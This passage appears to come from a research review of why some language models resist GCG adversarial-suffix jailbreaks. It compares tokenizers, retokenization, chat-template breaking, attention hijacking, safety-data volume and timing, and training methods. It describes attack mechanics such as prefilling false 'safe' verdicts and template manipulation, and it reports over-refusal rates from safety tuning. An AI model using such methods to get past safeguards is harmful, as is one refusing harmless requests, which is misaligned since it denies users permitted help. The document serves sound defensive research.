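The tokenizer is more likely to matter in transfer attacks, because the target model may split the suffix into tokens that the search did not cover. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* reports that suffixes optimized on several models tend to split into mostly the same tokens on each. Suffixes can still transfer between models with different tokenizers. Only 54% of Llama 2's tokens are also in the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the suffixes of Zou and colleagues often worked on those models. A low transfer rate could result from the tokenizer, the training or both.

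### Experiments that change only the tokenizer

The comparisons above show that the tokenizer can't explain the large gaps. It could still have a smaller effect, but measuring that would take models that differ only in their tokenizer. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 such models, each with about a billion parameters. The models share the same architecture, starting values, mix of data and number of training tokens, and their vocabularies range from 259 tokens to more than 256,000.

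Altıntaş and colleagues then tested the models on simple questions in five languages, altered with typos, missing accents, unusual characters and other changes that affect the tokens but usually not the meaning. They measured the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. The average drop ranged from 17% to 27% across models. The most robust model used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 tokens learned from English alone. The drop was 22% for the model that reads single bytes, which has the 259-token vocabulary, and 26% for one with more than 256,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that TokenMonster does well because it splits a word in much the same way wherever the word appears, but the tokenizers differ in too many ways to confirm this.

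So the tokenizer does affect robustness to ordinary noise, and vocabulary size is a poor guide to the effect. But this is weak evidence about robustness to GCG. The TokSuite models have had no safety training, so they have no refusals to break, and typos aren't chosen to cause failure as GCG's tokens are. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a byte-level model solved more altered programming problems than a tokenizer-based one (18.7% against 14.9%) despite doing worse on the originals, but those alterations weren't an optimized attack either.

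No one appears to have published an ablation that changes only the tokenizer, gives every model the same safety training and then runs GCG. Such an experiment could start from existing models. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists several sets of released models that differ in tokenizer, including a pair of 8-billion-parameter designs trained with equal computation. A good experiment would need several training runs per tokenizer, because *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models can differ in their weaknesses by chance, even when their training is the same.

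### Retokenization as a defense

Researchers have more often kept the tokenizer and changed how it splits a particular prompt. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues tested BPE-dropout, which skips a random share of the merges so that the model receives the same text in smaller pieces. This should disrupt a suffix that depends on an exact sequence of tokens. The table gives attack success rates with normal tokenization and with 40% of merges skipped, using suffixes found by a search on Vicuna and Guanaco.

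| Model | Suffix, normal (%) | Suffix, retokenized (%) | No suffix, normal (%) | No suffix, retokenized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79 | 52 | 6 | 11 |
| Guanaco 7B | 95 | 52 | 31 | 33 |
| Falcon 7B | 70 | 78 | 78 | 73 |

Subtracting the rate without a suffix from the rate with one gives the suffix's effect. With the defense in place, this effect fell from 73 points to 41 on Vicuna and from 64 to 19 on Guanaco. The suffixes thus depended partly on their exact tokens, though more than half of the effect remained on Vicuna. We can learn little from Falcon, because it complied with most requests anyway and the suffixes had not transferred to it. An adaptive attack using strings that are hard to split further did no better than the original, but Jain and colleagues had optimized it without the defense in place, so a stronger adaptive attack might do better.

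Changing the characters in an adversarial suffix can weaken the attack more than changing how the suffix is split into tokens. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), inserting random characters equal to 10% of a GCG suffix, or replacing a block of that size, cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. This helps developers who can alter incoming prompts, but it doesn't explain why an unaltered suffix works on one model and fails on another.

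Retokenization also lowered Vicuna's score on a test of general helpfulness from 54.4 to 47.6 and nearly doubled its compliance with plain harmful requests. Jain and colleagues suspected that safety training teaches a model to refuse requests only in their usual tokenization. Geh and colleagues later confirmed that an unusual tokenization can weaken refusal without changing the request's text.

One remedy is to train on unusual tokenizations. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) found that fine-tuning with random tokenization makes a model's answers more robust to random and adversarial tokenizations. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) applied the idea to refusal. They trained a copy of each model to behave on unusually tokenized prompts as the frozen original did on the same prompts tokenized normally.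 On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, this cut the success rate of tokenization attacks from 40% to 2%. The training set had to include harmful requests, because with harmless ones alone the rate fell only to 31.5%.

Wolf and colleagues also attacked the trained models with BEAST, a token-level attack that builds a suffix without gradients. They ran it directly on each model, and the table gives its success rates.

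| Training | Llama 3.2 3B (%) | Gemma 3 4B (%) | OLMo 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 41.0 | 46.5 | 65.5 |
| Random splits in prompts and answers | 26.5 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| Match the frozen copy's output probabilities | 22.5 | 73.5 | 81.6 |
| Match its internal state at the end of the prompt | 17.0 | 24.5 | 45.5 |
| Match its internal state at the end of the prompt and through the answer | 29.5 | 76.0 | 74.5 |

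BEAST's success rate on OLMo 2 ranged from 40% to 82% depending on the training method, even though the tokenizer stayed the same. Two of the methods made the model much better at handling unusual token splits but worse at resisting optimized suffixes. This is strong evidence that training can matter more than the tokenizer, and that robustness to unusual splits is a different property from resistance to optimized suffixes.

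Matching the internal state at the end of the prompt was the only method that lowered BEAST's success on all three models. However, it cut Gemma 3's accuracy on a mathematics test by 54 percentage points, and 41% of that model's responses under attack were degenerate text, such as one token repeated many times. Wolf and colleagues did not count those responses as successes, so BEAST's lower success on Gemma 3 partly reflects a model too damaged to comply. The OLMo 2 result is more convincing because that model lost only about 5 points on the same test.

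### The chat template

A language model sees a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. The chat template marks where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. For a single request, the sequence is roughly

$$b,\; r_{\text{user}},\; m,\; e,\; b,\; r_{\text{assistant}}$$

where $b$ opens a turn, $r$ names the speaker, $m$ is the message and $e$ closes the turn. The model then writes its reply. A GCG suffix goes at the end of $m$, so a few template tokens always stand between the suffix and the reply.

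Safety training uses the chat template, and a model may learn to refuse mainly within it. In *ChatBug* (2025), Jiang, Xu and colleagues tested eight models on inputs that broke the template by omitting or changing its markers, or by extending the user's text into the space reserved for the reply. Llama 3 complied with none of the harmful requests in the normal format, but with 94% under the change that worked best against it. The corresponding rates were 95% for Vicuna, 48% for Claude 3 and 36% for Llama 2 Chat. Breaking the template also raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2 Chat from 33% to as much as 68%.

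The exact markers seem to matter less than having some markers. The two Llama models complied with at most 3.3% of requests when Jiang and colleagues gave them another family's template. Vicuna complied with 38% under one of the same templates. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat share a base model, so the difference must come from their later training, as it did with GCG.

A company that runs its own model can prevent some of this by adding the markers itself. The interfaces to Claude and Gemini did not let Jiang and colleagues change the markers, but did let them put text in the reply's space. The researchers also trained Vicuna on examples of both kinds of attack. After 20 passes through the data, no attack succeeded more than 6.4% of the time, and the model's score on a conversation test fell from 6.28 to 6.02 out of 10. They tested only the kinds of attack they had trained on, so the result may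 not extend to others. With either a reminder to behave responsibly or *SafeDecoding* (2024), a method that favors safer tokens as the model writes, some attacks still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Errors in applying the template can also distort measurements. Wolf and colleagues found that their software had left out a line break during the search and omitted the assistant's marker when generating responses. After they corrected the code and reran the attack, its success rate on the original OLMo 2 fell from 56.5% to 40.0%. If such an error affected only one model in a comparison, it would look like a real difference in resistance.

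### How suffixes act on the template tokens

The template tokens just before the reply are central to how GCG works. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied this mainly in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using 1,200 suffixes. They focused on attention, the step in which a model updates its representation of a token using earlier tokens. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the final template tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of the attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the sequence had much less effect.

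They also ran the experiment in reverse, replacing the attention output at the template tokens in failed attacks with the output from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The path from the suffix to these tokens is therefore necessary for the attack and usually sufficient.

To measure the suffix's influence, let $y_i$ be the vector that token $i$ contributes through attention to the last template token in a given layer, and let $y$ be the sum of all these contributions. The dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

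$$D_T = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i\in T} y_i,\; y \right\rangle}{\lVert y\rVert^2},$$

and the scores of all the groups add up to 1. As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose the suffix contributes $(3,0)$, the request $(1,1)$ and everything else $(0,1)$. The total is $(4,2)$, and the dominance scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

In the upper half of Gemma 2's layers, GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the request's contribution shrank. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. At the last point before the reply, the model represents mostly the suffix and very little of the request it should refuse. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to hijack more strongly, with a moderate correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was clearest.

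This suggested a defense that needs no training. The researchers took the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens and reduced each to a tenth of its strength. On test sets where GCG had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on tests of knowledge and helpfulness fell by about 2 points at most. But the suffixes came from searches on the undefended models. An attacker who optimized against the defended model might find suffixes that spread their influence over many weaker links.

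Researchers have tested the account most thoroughly for text at the end of a message. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found that the position of the optimized tokens in the prompt substantially changes how often GCG succeeds. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that text placed at the start of the reply, after the template tokens, undermines safety more than a suffix does.

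Every chat model has template tokens, so their presence can't explain why some models resist attacks better than others. Models may differ in how well their representation of a harmful request at those tokens survives an adversarial suffix, and training can change that. Only one of Wolf and colleagues' methods reduced suffix attacks on all three models, and it trained the internal state at the last template token before the reply. They did not measure hijacking, so the connection between the two results is still a conjecture.

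## The amount of safety data and the stage at which it enters training

Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna share a tokenizer and a base model, but Llama 2 Chat was trained on far more examples of how to respond to harmful requests. The amount of safety data may therefore explain why Llama 2 Chat resists GCG better. Many experiments have varied that amount, but most tested the resulting models on plain harmful requests or human-written jailbreaks. The few that ran GCG mostly changed the pretraining data.

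### Four meanings of "more safety data"

Researchers use the phrase for at least four different quantities:

- the number of safety examples
- their share of all the examples in a stage of training
- the variety of harms and attack styles they cover
- the point in training at which the model first sees them

With $n_s$ safety examples and $n_g$ general ones, safety examples make up a share $n_s/(n_s+n_g)$ of the data. Adding 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones gives a share of 9%. Adding 100,000 to 900,000 gives 10%, almost the same share with fifty times as many safety examples. An experiment that adds safety examples to a fixed set of general ones raises both the number of safety examples and their share, so it can't show which of them matters.

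More refusals in the training data should make an agreeing opening less likely, so GCG would start from a higher loss. For example, if extra safety data cut the probability of that opening from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the starting loss would rise by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. But extra refusals of ordinarily worded requests may have little effect once a gibberish suffix is attached. Only a test with optimized suffixes can show which effect is larger.

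### Volume tests in post-training

A few hundred examples are enough to make a model refuse most plain requests. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 general instructions and up to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request from an existing red-teaming collection with a GPT-3.5 response, usually a refusal. Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or about 2% to 5% of the mixture, made responses much less harmful and hardly changed scores on general benchmarks.

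The safety data also caused over-refusal. When the researchers asked 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of them.

Bianchi and colleagues deliberately left adversarial attacks out of their study, and they expected skilled attackers to get past their models. One result suggests their safety training generalized narrowly. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I...?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models whose safety training used instructions. If a change of grammar weakens the effect, there is little reason to expect it to hold against an optimized string of nonsense tokens. A model trained on a few hundred safety demonstrations can refuse plain requests and still be vulnerable to GCG.

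Meta ran a similar test on a larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023). It kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and varied the number of safety samples from zero to about 100,000. As the safety data grew, the safety scores rose and the helpfulness scores held steady. The scores came from reward models, so they only indirectly measure how often a model complies. Meta acknowledged that the finished Llama 2 Chat sometimes refuses acceptable requests or pads its answers with safety details.

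Of the tests that varied the amount of safety data, Meta's is the closest to the one model family that stood out in HarmBench, so GCG results for the model variants it compared would have been very informative. But Meta published its report in July 2023, the same month Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, and the test used no optimized suffixes. It shows that more safety data improved Llama 2's responses to risky prompts of the kind people write, though not whether the same data produced the resistance to GCG.

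In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) later tested how the amount of safety data affects resistance to written jailbreaks. They built a dataset called Egida by combining 2,949 harmful requests with 18 jailbreak styles. They then used DPO to further train four models that already had safety training, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Qwen2.5. Each training pair contrasted an unsafe response the model itself had produced with a safe response from another model. Every pair concerned safety, so the number of safety examples varied but their share of the DPO data stayed at 100%.

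The researchers tested the models on harm topics and jailbreak styles that they had kept out of training. Training on the full set cut attack success rates by 10% to 30%, and most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which kept improving at a roughly constant rate as the data grew. Model family mattered so much that, after 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The effect of a given amount of safety data depends on the training that came before it, so counting examples is a poor way to compare models from different developers.

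Over-refusal also differed between models. With nearly 4,000 pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts in two over-refusal tests. With 50,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35% on one test and 70% on the other. The largest Qwen's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that adding more training examples lowered attack success more than adding variety did. They trained on one to six groups of harm topics and one to twelve jailbreak styles, and more variety lowered attack success in some cases, but not significantly. However, all of the styles were templates in readable text, so even twelve of them cover a narrow range of inputs compared with what GCG can produce. The result therefore gives no reason to think that variety is unimportant against optimized suffixes.

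Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, extended the range to 100–63,094 preference pairs on a small Qwen2.5 model. They used a written jailbreak that tells the model to avoid its usual refusal phrases. The jailbreak succeeded less often as the data grew, and filtered pairs worked better than the original ones, so data quality matters as well as quantity.

They also found that later training can undo the benefit. Averaged over three models, DPO cut the success rate of a role-play template from 41% to 3%. Fine-tuning the same models on harmless instructions then raised it to 44%. A model trained on a large amount of safety data may therefore show little effect from it if other training followed.

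### Safety data in pretraining

Post-training adds thousands of safety examples to a model already trained on billions of words of other text. Some researchers suspect that this leaves the underlying model mostly unchanged, and have moved safety data into pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text they had rated for harm from 0 to 5. They rewrote harmful passages to explain the risks. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into educational articles about why the requested behavior is wrong.

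All the models then went through instruction tuning that included the same public safety datasets. Afterward, they all complied with almost no plain harmful requests. Differences appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but still tend to weaken refusals.

| Pretraining data | Success rate of plain harmful requests after mathematics fine-tuning (%) |
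|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only text rated 0 for harm | 43.8 |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral education articles | 20.0 |

Removing harmful text made the result slightly worse, but adding text about how to treat harmful subjects improved it. Each of the last three rows keeps the material from the row above, so the table can't separate the effect of the kind of safety data from the effect of the amount.

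Maini and colleagues also inserted a special tag into harmful passages, so that the model learns to predict the tag when text turns harmful. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses these predictions to choose among several continuations generated in parallel, repeatedly discarding the half in which the tag is most likely to come next. After the mathematics fine-tuning, models that learned the tag in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for models that learned it only in instruction tuning.

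Safety behavior learned early in training therefore seems harder to remove by fine-tuning. Resistance to GCG is a different property, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while GCG changes only its input. *Safety Pretraining* did not test its models against GCG, but later researchers used it to attack models of the same design.

### When the safety data starts

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data entered training but kept the kinds of data the same. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, introducing the safety data at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, the model trained only on text rated safe. After giving every model the same post-training, they optimized GCG suffixes directly on each one.

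With ordinary decoding, GCG's success did not noticeably depend on when safety data entered training. With SafeBeam, models that first saw safety data 20% or 60% of the way through training resisted GCG much better than models that saw it from the beginning or never saw it. The paper's introduction describes the benefit of a delayed start in broader terms, but against GCG it appeared only with SafeBeam.

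The two results suggest that pretraining on safety data gave the decoding method a better signal for discarding harmful continuations but didn't make the model itself harder to push into agreement. SafeBeam may also look stronger here than it is, because GCG's usual loss ignores the tag. An adaptive attacker could search for a suffix that both produces the agreeing opening and suppresses the tag.

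Timing and amount also changed together. A model that starts safety training at the beginning sees the mixture with safety data for all 600 billion tokens, one that starts at 20% sees it for 480 billion, and one that starts at 60% sees it for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing itself must matter because safety did not rise steadily with the amount. Their result rules out the idea that more safety data is always better, but an ideal intermediate amount would produce the same pattern. To separate timing from amount, a researcher would have to keep the number of safety tokens fixed and move them to different points in training.

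### Toxic text and activation steering

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the idea that a model trained on some toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so that developers can suppress it more precisely. Filtering is based on the opposite assumption, that a model is safer if it never reads harmful text. They trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on a fixed amount of clean web text, with posts from the forum 4chan making up between 0% and 25% of the total. They suppressed toxicity with activation steering, which shifts some of the model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it writes.

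Without steering, GCG succeeded on 80% of 200 harmful requests against the model trained on clean text and 82% against the model trained with 10% toxic text. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%.

Steering had a large effect, but toxic data alone had none. The evidence for combining them is the gap between 46% and 38.5%, or 15 requests out of 200. A rough 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from −2 to 17 points, so chance could explain it. Strong steering also damaged the models. On ordinary text, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token fell by about 24% for the clean model and 46% for the toxic one. Some attacks on the toxic model may have failed because it could no longer write a coherent answer.

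The unsteered models had not been trained to refuse either, so much of the 80% may be compliance that needed no suffix. The experiment is better evidence about steering than about safety data. Its most useful result on safety data is that a large change in the training data did not change GCG's success rate.

### Training a model to check its own text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest GCG results on the stage of training because they changed pretraining and post-training separately. They inserted a short reflection into the training text after each passage of up to about 100 words. The reflection states whether the passage was safe, and the text stops if it was not. In post-training, they began each response with a reflection on the request, then added reflections after each passage as before. The resulting model keeps assessing the safety of what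 it reads and writes, and it can stop partway through an answer.

The table shows the share of harmful requests for which GCG got a response that a judge labeled compliant. The requests come from two sets, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench. Each model has 1.7 billion parameters.

| Reflections in pretraining | Reflections in post-training | GCG, DirectHarm4 (%) | GCG, AdvBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21.2 | 35.7 |
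| Yes | No | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| No | Yes | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The model in the first row had ordinary safety training, with two public safety datasets in its fine-tuning mixture, and complied with almost no plain harmful requests. The 21.2% understates how often its refusals failed under attack. On DirectHarm4, 90% of its responses under attack contained no refusal, but many of them didn't really answer the request. A small model can stop refusing and still be too weak to give a harmful answer.

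Reflections in post-training account for most of the improvement. Adding them to pretraining as well helped further, but reflections in pretraining alone had no effect on DirectHarm4 and made the AdvBench result much worse. According to the researchers, post-training data without reflections differs too much from the pretraining data for the habit to carry over to the finished model. Variation between training runs may also have contributed to the AdvBench increase from 36% to 60%. The effect of safety data in one stage depended on what the other stage contained, so adding it earlier did not always help.

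The number of reflections also mattered, but not consistently. In a test on smaller models with 360 million parameters, GCG succeeded on 1% of AdvBench prompts and 4% of DirectHarm4 prompts when there was a reflection every 100 words, and on 22% and 30% when there was one every 200 words. Longer intervals showed no clear trend, and at 1,000 words the DirectHarm4 rate was back down to 6%.

These results depend on an attack that aims at the usual target. A better-informed attacker might instead try to make the model's reflection declare the request safe. The researchers tested something close to this in a small artificial world of invented drugs and side effects. They used prefilling, which means they wrote the first word of the model's response and let the model continue. Against the model with reflections only in post-training, starting with a verdict of "safe" succeeded on 44% of harmful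 questions, compared with 26% for starting with "The". Against the model with reflections in both stages, the rates were 8% and 4%. The false verdict worked roughly twice as well as the neutral opening, so a GCG suffix optimized to produce a false verdict might also do better than the standard one.

### Why safety data alone is not enough

The evidence suggests that safety data alone, in the kinds and amounts tested so far, does not reliably make a model resist GCG. Ordinary safety fine-tuning left the first model in the table above open to GCG, and the timing of safety data in pretraining made no noticeable difference under ordinary decoding. Li, Tang and colleagues also attacked a model trained on six times as many tokens as their own models. This was SafeLM, released by Maini and colleagues, whose pretraining data included filtered text, rewritten text and refusals. SafeLM refused nearly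 all harmful requests when they were made without an attack, but GCG still broke it easily.

The artificial world helps explain why cleaning the data doesn't solve the problem. The researchers counted a statement as harmful if it started from a dangerous effect and named a drug that causes it. They removed all such statements from the training data but kept those that started from a drug and named its effects, which a patient might need. The trained model could still infer a drug from its effect, and it answered 31% of the harmful questions correctly when the researchers prefilled its response. Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought this figure close to zero but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

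A model that knows enough to be useful will therefore usually be able to produce some harmful answers, so safety depends on whether it declines to, and GCG attacks that decision. The reflection results suggest that how a model learns to handle harmful requests can matter more than how many refusals it is trained on, since both fine-tuning mixtures came from the same source and differed mainly in the added reflections.

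No study appears to have varied the number of ordinary safety examples in post-training over a wide range and then run GCG directly on each model. The pretraining experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters, with far less safety work than Llama 2 Chat received. Meta's 100,000 safety samples could have contributed to Llama 2 Chat's resistance, perhaps only in combination with its other training. To test this, a researcher could train copies of one model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 safety examples at a constant share of the mixture, attack each copy with a full GCG budget, and measure over-refusal.

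### Uneven coverage of harms

Safety datasets rarely cover all harms equally. Some of Egida's 27 fine-grained topics have so few examples that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend merging them into broader groups for analysis. Uneven training can leave a model strong in one area and weak in another, and a single success rate hides this. If a fraction $w_k$ of the test requests belongs to harm category $k$, the overall rate is

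$$\mathrm{ASR} = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{ASR}_k .$$

Suppose an attack on a model succeeds on 10% of requests about weapons and 60% of requests about fraud. The overall success rate would be 20% on a test set with 80% weapons requests and 20% fraud requests, but 35% on an even split. Changing the test set could even reverse the ranking of two models with different gaps in their safety data.

Llama 2 Chat shows a mild version of this. Human raters found relatively more violations when people sought medical, legal or similar advice than in the other categories, partly because responses lacked a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not a professional. The rate was still low. Omitting a disclaimer is very different from giving instructions for a crime, but both count as one violation.

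Missing topics in the safety data seem to weaken a model's defenses against written jailbreaks less than one might expect. The models in the Egida study improved on topics they had not trained on, and attack success differed much more between jailbreak styles than between topics. Guan and colleagues trained models on cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity alone and found that DPO on one of these domains also improved safety in general. A model apparently learns something about refusing harmful requests that carries over from one topic to another.

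It is less clear whether this holds under GCG. In *Beyond Safe Data*, the model with ordinary safety training complied with 21% of DirectHarm4 requests and 36% of AdvBench requests under GCG. In HarmBench, Llama 2 Chat did much worse on requests with background text than on short ones. Those request sets differ in wording, length and subject, so the gaps may have nothing to do with missing topics. A direct test would remove one harm category from the safety data, keep the total number of examples the same, and compare GCG's success on that category before and after.

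## Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning

Developers can use safety examples to train a model to imitate safe responses or to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones (preference optimization). Llama 2 Chat was trained in both ways, while Vicuna, which has the same base model, was trained only by imitation. Preference optimization is therefore an obvious possible cause of Llama 2 Chat's resistance. Meade and colleagues found strong support for this among released models, but when Ehghaghi and colleagues later attacked successive checkpoints of Tulu 3, they found that preference optimization had made the model easier to break.

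### What each method optimizes

Write $x$ for a request, $y$ for a response and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that response. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a desired response $y^+$ for each request and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+)}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big].$$

GCG's loss has the same form as the SFT loss, but GCG minimizes it by changing the suffix rather than the weights, and its target is agreement rather than refusal. The SFT loss doesn't include unsafe responses, so they become less likely only because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1.

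Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on responses that the model writes itself. A reward model scores each one, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\text{reward}(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one SFT produced, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift into behavior that scores well but is useless, such as giving the same refusal to every request.

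*Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that this penalty also preserves harmful responses. The reference model gives them some probability, and the penalty keeps the new model close to it. The formula for the ideal solution shows why:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\text{reward}(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the reference model answers a harmful request 20% of the time and otherwise refuses, and a refusal earns one point more than an answer. The ideal model then answers 3% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and about once in 88,000 tries with $\beta = 0.1$. The probability of answering can become tiny but never reaches zero, so there is always some probability for a token-level attack to increase.

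Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from pairs, each with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on how much the preferred response gains on the rejected one, relative to the reference model, so it can fall even when both become less likely. For example, if training halves the probability of the preferred, safe response but makes the rejected, unsafe one a thousand times less likely, the loss for that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.43 (with $\beta = 0.1$). The probability taken from both must go to other responses,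 which may be different refusals or different ways of complying.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model only for correct answers to tasks that a program can check, so the model gets no reward for refusing harmful requests.

DPO and RLHF train directly against unsafe responses, which may make the agreeing opening that GCG targets less likely than it is after SFT. But all three objectives average over the requests in the training data, so unless those requests include optimized suffixes, any resistance to GCG has to generalize from other examples.

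### Released models under a long search

Meade and colleagues studied 13 released models. Six had gone through preference optimization for safety: two versions each of Llama 2 Chat, Gemma and Starling. The other seven, which include Vicuna, Koala and Guanaco, had not. They also trained several models of their own to compare ways of teaching refusal.

They optimized three 20-token suffixes directly on each model. Each suffix had to work on the same 25 requests, and each search ran for up to 24 hours. The table shows how far the attack had progressed after 100 steps on the models they compared most closely. ΔASR counts only the harmful responses that the suffix adds.

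| Model | How it learned to refuse | ΔASR after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | SFT, RLHF and human red teaming | 0 |
| Starling 7B-β | Preference optimization | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | Imitation of conversations with closed models | 40 points or more |
| Imitation of Llama 2 Chat, 7B | SFT on Llama 2 Chat's responses | 40 points or more |
| Saferpaca 7B | SFT with 2,000 safety examples | 40 points or more |
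| SelfAlign 7B | SFT on data that a base model wrote from human guidelines | 40 points or more |
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B, SFT | SFT on human preference data | 40 points or more |
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B, DPO | DPO on the same data | Rose as fast as on the SFT models |

The four 7-billion-parameter SFT models all start from the same base model as Llama 2 Chat, so neither pretraining nor the tokenizer can explain the gap. Longer searches didn't close the gap. After 24 hours of searching on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, two of the three suffixes drew no harmful response to any of the 25 requests, and the average ΔASR was 4 points.

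Suffixes optimized on the SFT models also worked on other requests, including some for hate speech, a topic not included in the search. Meade and colleagues also tried suffixes from 21 combinations of source models. Many worked on Koala and Saferpaca, but almost none worked on Llama 2 Chat 7B or Starling 7B-β.

When Mazeika and colleagues did the easier task of searching for a separate suffix for each request, GCG succeeded on about a third of the standard HarmBench requests against Llama 2 Chat. Results for the preference-optimized models also varied widely between searches, so three searches per model give only a rough average.

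Starling is weaker evidence than the table suggests. In HarmBench, GCG succeeded on 89% of standard requests against a Starling 7B model and 86% against OpenChat, which uses the same chat template and had no specific safety training. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes from other models mostly failed on both, even though OpenChat had no preference optimization for safety. But they gave both models the Llama 2 system message, which tells the assistant not to produce harmful content, and this difference in setup could account for part of the conflict with HarmBench. Without Starling, the evidence from released models rests on Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, whose developers did much more than choose an algorithm.

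### A model that copied Llama 2 Chat's answers

Meade and colleagues built the imitation model in the table to test whether one model can gain resistance by training on another's responses. They collected Llama 2 Chat's responses to requests from conversations that people had shared online, then fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on these requests and responses. They kept Llama 2 Chat's template and system message.

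The copy learned to refuse harmful requests, and across five sets of them it gave fewer harmful responses on average than Starling 7B-β. Yet GCG jailbroke it within the first few steps, while Llama 2 Chat gave no additional harmful responses after 100 steps. Two models with the same base and nearly the same behavior on plain requests can therefore respond very differently to an attack.

A likely reason is that a written response doesn't show the probabilities it was sampled from. Suppose one model begins to agree with a harmful request once in a thousand tries and another once in a million. Their responses will look the same in a training set, because both nearly always refuse. A model trained on those responses learns that refusal is more likely than agreement, but not how much more likely, and GCG's success depends on that difference. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model trained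 on Llama 2 Chat's full probabilities, rather than its responses, would inherit more of its resistance.

This doesn't prove that the copy was less resistant because it lacked RLHF. The copy was trained on requests from ordinary users, while Llama 2 Chat was trained on about 100,000 safety samples, many of them written to elicit unsafe responses. Meta also trained its smaller chat models partly on responses from the largest one, so the resistant model also learned partly by imitation. A fairer test would fine-tune a base model on Llama 2 Chat's responses to Meta's safety prompts.

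### The same data with SFT and with DPO

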